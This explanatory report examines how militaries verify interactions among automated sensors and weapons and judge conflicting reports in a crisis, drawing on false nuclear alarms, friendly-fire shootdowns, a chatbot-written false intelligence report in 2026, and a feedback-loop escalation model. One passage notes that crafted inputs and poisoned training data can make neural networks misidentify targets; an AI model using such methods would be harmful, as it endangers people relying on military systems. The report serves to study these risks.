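# Verifying machine-to-machine interactions and deciding which automated device to trust in a military crisis

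## What are the two problems, and what does a reader need to know first?

Armed forces use networks of machines to watch for threats and sometimes to respond to them. Radars, satellites, uncrewed vehicles and software share data, and some of them act on it before any person has looked at it. A military crisis is a confrontation between states that could start or widen fighting. During a crisis, a commander who depends on such a network needs to know what the machines will do together and which of them to trust when their reports conflict.

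An invented case shows how the two needs differ. Two allied warships are passing through a disputed strait. The leading ship's radar reports a missile twenty kilometres away, a little over a minute from impact. The ship's drone has its camera on the same stretch of sea and shows no missile. The second ship receives the first ship's radar data over a link, and its defensive system has already turned its launchers and switched on the radar that guides its interceptors. A rival's patrol vessel is close enough to detect that radar. The captain of the leading ship has perhaps forty seconds to decide what to do.

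The captain's first problem, the interaction problem, is to predict the chain of reactions. The allied ship responded to a radar report, and the rival's vessel may respond to the allied ship, but nobody aboard any of the three vessels has chosen the sequence. The interaction problem covers every exchange in which one machine's output or behaviour changes another's, whether through a data link, as between the allies, or because one machine observes the other, as with the rival. The second problem, the trust problem, is to judge whether there is a missile at all when a radar reports one and a camera does not.

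Either problem can arise without the other. Even if the missile is real and every report is accurate, the allied ship's response may set off the rival's defences. Even if no other machine reacts, the captain still has to choose between the radar and the camera. In practice, the two problems tend to make each other worse. A captain who takes the allied ship's turning launchers as further evidence of a missile is counting the same radar report twice, because that report made the launchers turn.

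### From sensor to decision

A report passes through several stages before anyone acts on it, and it can go wrong at each.

The process starts with detection, when a radar receives an echo and software compares its strength with a threshold. If the threshold is low, waves or birds will sometimes cause a false alarm, a report of something that is not there. A high threshold may cause a missed detection, a failure to report something that is there, such as a small or distant missile. For a given sensor, moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. The drone's empty picture is therefore evidence against a missile only to the extent that its camera would have shown one. An adversary can interfere with detection without touching the equipment, by overwhelming the sensor with noise (jamming) or feeding it decoys and false signals. Software that recognises objects can also be deceived.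 *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains that false data built for the purpose can make a neural network misidentify something with high confidence, and that an attacker who corrupts the training data can make the network learn the wrong thing from the start.

Software then joins successive detections into a track, the system's running estimate of an object's existence, position and movement. It may merge two objects into one track, split one object into two, or keep a track after the object has gone. It may also attach the wrong identity, which then stays with the track. Delay, loss or forgery can alter the track as it is sent over a data link.

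Next, a computer called the aggregator combines the tracks and reports from many sources into one picture, a step called sensor fusion. The best-documented current example is the Maven Smart System, a US military program built by the software company Palantir. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data into a single display that replaces eight or nine separate systems (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Jack Shanahan, former director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that Maven draws on 170 sources. Fusion can use one sensor's evidence to correct another's mistake. It can also count information from a single source several times, as the captain might,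 or match a new observation to outdated reference data.

Outdated data appears to have caused the worst known error of the 2026 US campaign against Iran. On the first day, 28 February, a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible. A preliminary military assessment, summarised by Klare, found that US intelligence maps had not recorded the building's conversion from part of a military base to a school, so on that account no sensor failed. Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was an unlikely cause, while press reports collected in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) mention ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

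Software may then use the fused picture to recommend an action. Maven proposes which unit should strike a target, from what direction and with which munitions. A recommendation can be wrong even when the picture is right, because the software ranks options by a measure that leaves out what matters most in a crisis, such as how the other side will interpret the action. Information about uncertainty also tends to be lost before it reaches the commander. An identification that was 60 per cent likely at the sensor can appear on the commander's map as a plain symbol, with no indication of doubt.

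The last stage is the decision, by a person or by a rule that people wrote in advance. When a target appears suddenly during fighting, Shanahan said, a senior commander may have less than ten minutes to approve or reject a strike. The danger is that the commander will hurriedly approve whatever is on the screen, which psychologists call automation bias.

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, lists what can go wrong, including human error, malfunctions, software coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyber attack. A commander who sees only the final display often cannot tell which of these has happened, because the display can look the same whether the radar is jammed, the software has a coding error or the sea is empty.

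### Who or what is deciding

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, chooses some of its actions without a person deciding each one. An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard. A system can be one without the other, though people often use the words interchangeably. Most of the long-range attack drones that Iran launched in 2026 followed preprogrammed routes with little or no AI, so they were uncrewed but not autonomous in this sense. A defensive system that picks its own targets is autonomous even on a ship with hundreds of sailors.

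For weapons, the current U.S. Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), distinguishes three arrangements. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches them to the looser phrases of public debate:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This roughly corresponds to a human "in the loop".
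- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. This is closest to a human "on the loop".
- An autonomous weapon without such supervision needs no further intervention once someone has activated it.

The same hardware can fall under more than one of these categories. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement, which puts the operator in the loop. The category depends on policy and settings, which outside observers can't see.

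The directive requires rigorous testing of armed systems, but it does not apply to unarmed platforms or to autonomous systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover the camera drone in the strait or, on a plain reading, stand-alone fusion software, although both influence what the weapons do. The directive also requires senior review of autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack by engaging objects such as missiles. The second ship's system, if it were American, would probably be exempt. The obvious reason for the exemption is that a crew may have no time to respond by hand. The exemption also means that the armed machines most likely to react first in a crisis can enter service with less senior review.

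Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is right. Suppose the second ship's system has a rule to prepare its interceptors within two seconds of receiving an allied missile track. Engineers can verify that it always does so, but they need validation to judge whether it should when a rival is watching and may be deceiving the ally's radar. The directive requires both for each system. However, the joint behaviour of two allied ships and a rival's patrol vessel usually has no specification, so engineers can't verify it until someone writes one.

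### What a crisis changes

Most automated systems earn their reputation in routine use. A crisis removes several of the conditions that made them reliable.

The most obvious difficulty is that the captain has no time to send a second drone or telephone the allied ship's engineers. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, used well, could give leaders more time to think by processing warning data faster. But they also expect the need to fight at machine speed to reduce that time, because a force that waits for a person may lose to one that does not.

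Crises are also rare, so there is little data on how a device performs in one. The difficulty is partly arithmetical. Suppose a detector reports 99 per cent of real missiles and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the periods when there is none. If a missile is present in one period out of 1,000, then 1,000 periods will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones, and any given alarm has roughly a 9 per cent chance of being real. If a missile is present in one period out of ten, that chance rises to about 92 per cent. The device is the same in both cases, but the base rate, meaning how likely the event was before the device reported it, has changed. In a crisis nobody knows whether the base rate is nearer to one in 1,000 or one in ten.

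Sensors can fail by accident, as in bad weather, but an opponent can also make them fail deliberately. Opponents study a radar's weak points and have the most reason to jam or deceive the sensors that a commander most needs, so peacetime test results may not hold against them. Horowitz and colleagues add that older, rule-based automation, which follows if-then instructions written in advance, often performs poorly in situations its designers did not foresee.

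Finally, a state cannot inspect its rival's software, which is half of the interaction. Allies can in principle share designs and test their systems together, but a rival has reasons to keep its software secret. The rival's software may also be riskier than the state's own. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept more dangerous forms of automation when they fear losing their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

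The danger is escalation, and the literature separates two unintended kinds. Accidental escalation follows from an accident or malfunction, as when the second ship fires at a phantom missile and the interceptor comes down on the patrol vessel. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw, as when the captain orders the guidance radar on as a precaution and the rival's crew treats it as the start of an attack. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a 2023 risk survey for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, connects these outcomes to ordinary technical weaknesses. A system that is not robust can malfunction, and the malfunction can lead states to miscalculate. The historical record is somewhat reassuring, since Horowitz and colleagues knew of no case of accidental war, but nearly all of that record comes from a time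 when people mediated between the two sides' machines.

### How far such systems are in use in 2026

The US military uses AI data fusion on a large scale. According to a White House count that Klare reports, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the 2026 campaign, about 340 a day, with Maven helping to identify targets and choose weapons. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check what they were approving, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when one system combines so much of the intelligence.

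The campaign is strong evidence that a military will rely on fused, machine-made pictures under pressure. It is weaker evidence about the interaction problem, because the United States largely chose the pace of its strikes and Iran's drones carried little AI that could react to American machines. About three months into the war, speakers on the Council on Foreign Relations panel could not point to a true AI-enabled drone swarm anywhere in the world. They saw single operators in Ukraine controlling five to ten drones at once.

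Official policy still puts people in charge of targeting, but military planners anticipate a larger role for AI. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current practice, and it describes future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Russia may already have gone further. Just Security describes the V2U, an attack drone deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly find, select and hit a target without an operator.

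The number of military drones is also growing. Drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. By late November 2026, the US Army had delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects" (small uncrewed aircraft that troops release from vehicles, aircraft or the ground) to 11 divisions and three task forces, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

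On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the US military. It is to have powers like those of a military service, and systems will be tested in exercises and, where possible, combat to decide which to expand, according to Military Times's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The command is due to begin initial operations on 1 October 2027, and a commander must be nominated by 7 January 2027, according to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command also needs authorization from Congress, where support in the annual defence bill looked doubtful in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones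 For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

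## What happened when automated or AI-written reports were wrong in past crises?

Armed forces relied on automated reports long before Maven, and some of those reports were badly wrong. Investigators later reconstructed several of the cases minute by minute. Officers sometimes recognised the error before anyone took an irreversible step, but in other cases crews fired on an airliner or on their own side's jets.

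### False warnings of nuclear attack

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attack on North America, falsely showed a mass launch of Soviet missiles. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained what happened next in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom forwarded to Carter's national security adviser (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

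NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the display was false, and they began the procedures for a real attack. But officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from the sensors. Within a minute they noticed that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the radars and early-warning satellites were working normally and had detected none. A conference of senior officers judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alert.

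The missiles came from software that simulated an attack. It was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and its output somehow crossed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of work that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an inquiry by Congress's auditors, NORAD then set up a separate $16 million test centre so that nobody would need to run tests on the live system.

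Popular accounts of that morning are more dramatic than the documents. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert, although ten air-defence fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he was writing in secret within days of the event and admitted other mistakes, so his version is the better evidence. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that a call woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and that Brzezinski came within a minute of telephoning Carter. Gates had the story second-hand, and his time does not fit well with UPI (2019), which puts the alarm at 3 a.m. at NORAD in Colorado,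 or 5 a.m. in Washington.

A faulty part in a communications computer caused the next false alarms, in May and June 1980. NORAD regularly sent its command centres messages to check that the lines worked. These test messages had the format of a missile warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty part began to replace some of the zeros with twos.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the timing. On 3 June the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes the command had ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines, a precaution it took even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also began to show 200 missiles, and soon 220, all of which had supposedly landed already.

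The same screens also showed indications from the sensors, and these were blank. Brown wrote that duty officers therefore suspected a false alarm from the start. Even so, the bomber crews stayed on alert for about half an hour. Pacific Command, which had no missile data of its own, launched its airborne command post because senior officers elsewhere had convened a conference. The captain in the strait might react to an ally's turning launchers in much the same way.

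Engineers added a program to stop the error from recurring. When the fault returned on 6 June, the program did not catch it, and crews started their engines again. NORAD's commanders said at once that they had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended 17 minutes after it began. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. Technicians blamed a 46-cent chip, but Brown later told Carter that they could not make it fail again in tests.

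The fault was harder to diagnose because missile data reached NORAD's own screens by a route that bypassed the faulty part. NORAD was responsible for judging the warnings, but it never saw the false numbers. According to GAO, NORAD later installed a display of what it was sending to everyone else. It also changed the line checks to ordinary test messages, which a single wrong digit could not turn into a report of an attack.

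Brown concluded that people had caught the errors and that the warning system was fundamentally sound, though the 1980 failures weakened his confidence in its computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan thought the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political confrontation. He also thought that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape were overlooking design faults.

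Such a coincidence was plausible. GAO lists five warnings between October 1979 and June 1980 that led to a conference of senior officers. The one on 15 March 1980 came after Soviet troops fired four real missiles from the Kuril Islands in training, and one seemed at first to be heading towards the United States. The October warning came from a radar that registered a falling rocket body as a missile.

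The Soviet leadership learned of the 1979 alarm from American newspapers, if not earlier. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might start their own, and a US defence official would not rule it out.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was false. He later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars could not confirm an attack until the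 missiles rose above the horizon, and when the missiles should have been visible, the radars detected none. Investigators concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

American officers in 1979 could check the warning against working sensors before they decided, but Petrov had to decide before the second type of sensor could provide evidence. He later said he had thought the warning about equally likely to be real or false. His reasoning depended on a guess about American strategy, which would have misled him if an attack had begun with a small salvo. The story comes mainly from his interviews and the recollections of a former commander. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as genuine.

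### Aircraft mistaken for attackers

Officers who doubted a nuclear warning could wait a few minutes for more evidence, but a warship's captain who believes an aircraft is attacking may lose the ship by waiting.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack.

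The ship's combat system, Aegis, had the right information. A Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty examined its recordings, which show the aircraft transmitting a civilian identification code and climbing near 12,000 feet, at a speed of about 380 knots. The Pentagon's first public statement, which drew on the crew's reports, said the aircraft was at an altitude of about 7,800 feet and descending, at a speed of 450 knots.

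Warships identify an aircraft by querying it by radio, and its transponder replies with a code. When the Vincennes misidentified the airliner, an operator had set the query to cover the area around Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and did not move it as the airliner flew away. The ship probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator reported a code that the crew associated with F-14s.

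The altitude error is harder to explain. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators read it as a number on a small screen and had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort what they read, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment".

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew radioed warnings, but sent most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the aircraft no threat but did not intervene. Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

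During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot air-defence system relied on it when it was wrong and shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The crew sent an identification query, received no friendly reply and had about a minute to decide.

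A British board of inquiry found faults on both sides of that exchange. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, covering weapons from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. Some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

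On 2 April a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, later wrote that the officer in charge had ordered the launchers to be ready without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would fire by itself.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the identification equipment, which had already performed badly in exercises, and the way crews ran the system largely on automatic. The Army had trained them to trust the software, as they might have to under a heavy missile barrage. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. As with the missile detector, the base rate mattered: with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy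 attack, even a system that very rarely misclassified aircraft was likely to hit a friendly one.

Twenty-one years later, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two jets from its own carrier group. Hours earlier, the carrier Harry S. Truman had launched its first strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected. The group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, two F/A-18s were approaching the carrier to land, but the Gettysburg's crew had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

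The cruiser fired one interceptor at each jet, about a minute apart. The first crew ejected before impact and survived. The second jet's pilot accelerated and was about to eject when the missile's motor burned out. The missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The Navy published its investigation, with heavy redactions, a year later. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's equipment for querying aircraft had been failing intermittently and sometimes showed old data. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was also unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and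 restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems too.

The crew did not know how unreliable these devices were. The watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the identification fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The jets appeared to them as unknown contacts, and observers on the ship believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

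Others in the carrier group had correct information. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the same minute the Gettysburg began firing, the group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the cruiser had reported a missile. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the officer overseeing the battle for the admiral gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

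Navy officials have described the causes differently. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only human and organisational causes: too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the group. The ship had operated with the group on seven of the previous 45 days. Officials who briefed reporters also acknowledged that the identification fault was a software problem affecting other ships, and told TWZ that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

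The two explanations are compatible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available, and also criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of three Aegis cruisers, had given a more detailed account months earlier in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, based on unnamed sources. By his account, the ship correctly identified the jet twice but lost the information both times. He wrote that one operator received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage, and that another recognised the jet's radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in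 the ship's software. Press accounts of the investigation support his general point about faulty equipment, but not those two details.

### A chatbot's finding and an outdated map

Two errors from the 2026 war with Iran began in written intelligence and stored data, with no known sensor fault.

The only public account of the first case is a CNN story based on anonymous sources, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). In the spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Officers began planning to intercept it.

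An analyst at Special Operations Command had used AI to write the report, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which draws on the CNN story. The analyst gave intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

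The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format because producing one normally takes an analyst some work. Here the work behind the document had changed, but readers could not have known that from the page. Much the same happens when an identification rated "60 per cent likely" appears on a commander's map without that qualifier.

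Officials re-examined the report only shortly before the planned operation. By then armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is also unclear whether the analyst realised the chatbot had introduced an error, and which checks, if any, the report had passed.

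The most important unknown is what prompted the second look at the intelligence. A standing procedure may have required officials to check it before a boarding, which would mean a safeguard worked, though very late, or the military may have been lucky that one officer had doubts. Luck is at least plausible, because several US officials told CNN that no single set of standards exists for verifying what these AI tools produce, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*.

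The number of outlets that carried the story should not add to anyone's confidence in it, because they were all retelling CNN. Treating them as separate confirmations is the same mistake as the captain's when he counts one radar report twice. Some details also changed in the retelling. Ynetnews attributes the boarding preparations to four of CNN's sources, while Outlook India attributes them to two. TechRadar's headline changed weapons components to nuclear arms on board, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raised the stakes to World War III.

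The other case is the strike on the girls' school in Minab. If the preliminary assessment is correct that outdated maps were to blame, the weapon may have hit exactly the point that planners chose. The building's use at the time contradicted the old record, and either nobody checked that record against a recent source or the check failed. The Pentagon has not said who reviewed the target or how long they had.

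There is much less evidence about AI's part in the strike. There is no published official finding that AI selected the school, and the suggestions that it played a part come from press reports. An outdated map would have misled a planner working by hand just as easily. AI could still have contributed indirectly by speeding up the campaign and leaving less time to check each target, but that is an inference, and investigators have not reported it about Minab.

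### Where the errors lay and what caught them

| Case | Where the error began | What contradicted it | Time to decide | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Data: a test scenario on the live display | Working satellites and radars with no detections | Under 6 minutes | Officers with direct sensor data |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | A failed component that altered outgoing messages | Blank sensor indications on the same screens | About half an hour | Duty officers and NORAD's assessment |
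| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sensor: sunlight on clouds | The small number of missiles; later, radar | A few minutes | Petrov's judgement |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Reading of correct data | The ship's own altitude and identification data | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Nothing in time |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Software classification, with no transponder reply | The wider air picture, which the crew lacked | About 1 minute | Nothing in time |
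| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty identification equipment and software, then the crew's reading | Friendly tracks seen elsewhere in the group | Enough, according to investigators | Nothing before two launches |
| Minab, 2026 | Data: an outdated map, on preliminary findings | The building's present use | Unknown | Nothing in time |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Software: a chatbot's inference | The underlying intelligence | Unknown | A late re-examination, for unknown reasons |

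Only the 1983 alarm began with an incorrect sensor reading. Most of the other errors arose between the sensor and the person, in software, stored data or a message, so better sensors alone would not have prevented them.

Apart from Petrov's, the successful checks bypassed the faulty part of the system. In 1979 and 1980, officers compared the computer's output with the sensors that were supposed to have produced it, and in 2026 officials went back to the intelligence behind the finished report. Having more people look at the same display or read the same report would have helped much less. The cases also support requiring two different types of sensor to agree before anyone believes a warning, although that rule would not have corrected the map of Minab.

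A crew needs to know whether a device is working before it can interpret a missing report. In 1979, the lack of satellite warnings was good evidence that no attack was under way, because officers knew the satellites were working. Missing transponder replies misled crews in 2003 and 2024. They were poor evidence that an aircraft was hostile, because a broken transponder on a friendly aircraft or a broken receiver on a ship also results in no reply.

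The record does not support a general rule of trusting machines more or trusting them less. Fogarty's investigators thought the captain of the Vincennes would have done better to rely on Aegis alone, while the Gettysburg's investigators faulted its crew for relying too much on a later version of the same system. Psychologists have tested both over-reliance and under-reliance in experiments on automation bias, but the practical difference between these two cases was that the Vincennes had accurate data and the Gettysburg had faults its operators did not know about.

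These cases cannot show how often such errors happen or how often people catch them. A shootdown is hard to hide, but governments can keep a harmless false alarm secret for decades. For example, the six-second alarm of 28 May 1980, when one screen showed 9,000 missiles, became public only in 2012.

Officers recognized the warnings of 1979 and 1980 as false, but we can't assume they would do the same in a confrontation. Those warnings arrived with no other sign of war, so officers had good reason to doubt them. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were already in combat, where a real attack was far more likely and they expected one. That expectation was reasonable, but it made a false report more believable when they had the least time to check it.

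## How can machines that each work as designed escalate a crisis together?

Most of the false alarms and shootdowns of the past half-century began with a fault, such as a test scenario on a live screen or a broken transponder. Two machines can also escalate a crisis when neither has a fault and every operator follows the rules. In the strait, the allied ship switches on its guidance radar because its designers wanted it to prepare for missiles. The rival's patrol vessel may then ready its weapons because its designers wanted it to respond to guidance radars. Each response makes sense separately, but together they form a loop in which each vessel reacts to the other.

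### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose two rival states, X and Y, each have an automated defence with a level of readiness that the other side can observe. The level might stand for the number of radars switched on and launchers turned outwards. In every round, X's machine multiplies Y's last observed level by a number a and adds a constant c. Y's machine does the same to X's level with its own number b:

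- X's next level = a × (Y's last level) + c
- Y's next level = b × (X's last level) + c

The constant is the readiness each side would maintain if the other did nothing, and the multipliers measure how strongly each side reacts to the other.

If Y's level rises by one unit, X's rises by a units in response, and Y's then rises by a further a × b units. When a × b is below 1, each round of responses adds less than the last, and both levels settle. When a × b is above 1, each round adds more, and the levels grow without limit. With a = b = 0.9 and c = 1, both sides settle at 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. With a = b = 1.1 and c = 1, they never settle. The table gives each side's level when both start from zero.

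| Round | a = b = 0.9 | a = b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,163.9 |

An observer who saw only the first three rounds could hardly tell the two pairs apart.

A firing-range test would not distinguish them either. Suppose engineers test X's machine against a passive target whose level stays at 5. The machine goes to 5.5 if a = 0.9 and to 6.5 if a = 1.1, then stays there, so it looks steady in both cases. The test measures a, but stability depends on a × b, where b describes the rival's machine. A machine with a = 1.1 is stable against an opponent with b = 0.8 and unstable against one with b = 1.

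Suppose X's sensor makes one mistake and reports Y's level as 5 units too high. In the stable pair, with both sides at 10, X's machine reads 15 and goes to 14.5. Y's sensor correctly reports 14.5, so Y goes to 14.05. The excess shrinks by a tenth with each response, halving after seven responses and falling to about 0.6 after twenty. In the unstable pair, the same error grows by a tenth each time, to 13 units after ten responses and 34 after twenty, on top of the growth already under way. Repairing X's sensor after the first round makes no difference in either case, because by then Y really has raised its level and an accurate sensor will report the increase.

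The unstable pair can also operate for years without escalating. If the constant is zero and both sides start at zero, multipliers of 1.1 leave them at zero, so peacetime operation would not reveal the instability. A single false reading of one unit would then start the escalation, and the level would pass 10 after 25 responses.

Even a stable pair is safe only if nothing irreversible happens before the levels fall back, and real weapons have firing thresholds. If both sides had standing orders to fire at level 14, the false reading in the stable pair would have raised X to 14.5 and Y to 14.05, and both would have fired even though the effect of the error was already fading.

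The formula does not include speed, so twenty rounds end at the same levels whether they take nearly three weeks, at one round a day, or two seconds, at ten rounds a second. But speed does affect whether a person has time to notice the escalation and stop it.

### Two booksellers and a stock market

A pair much like the unstable one ran on Amazon in 2011. The Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen described the case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A researcher in his laboratory wanted a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91.

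Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching their prices, and *Amazon's $24m book* (Braverman, 2011) quotes them. Once a day a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Multiplied together, these give about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27 per cent a day and doubled roughly every three days. At that rate, prices take ten days to rise from $1.7 million to the peak of $23,698,655.93, which bordeebook's copy reached on 18 April.

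Profnath's program was undercutting its competitor the whole time. Its multiplier was below 1, so anyone who examined the program by itself would have expected it to hold prices down. Eisen, quoted in Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, said neither program had a sanity check on its prices. Someone at profnath eventually noticed and cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program then lowered its own price to $134.97.

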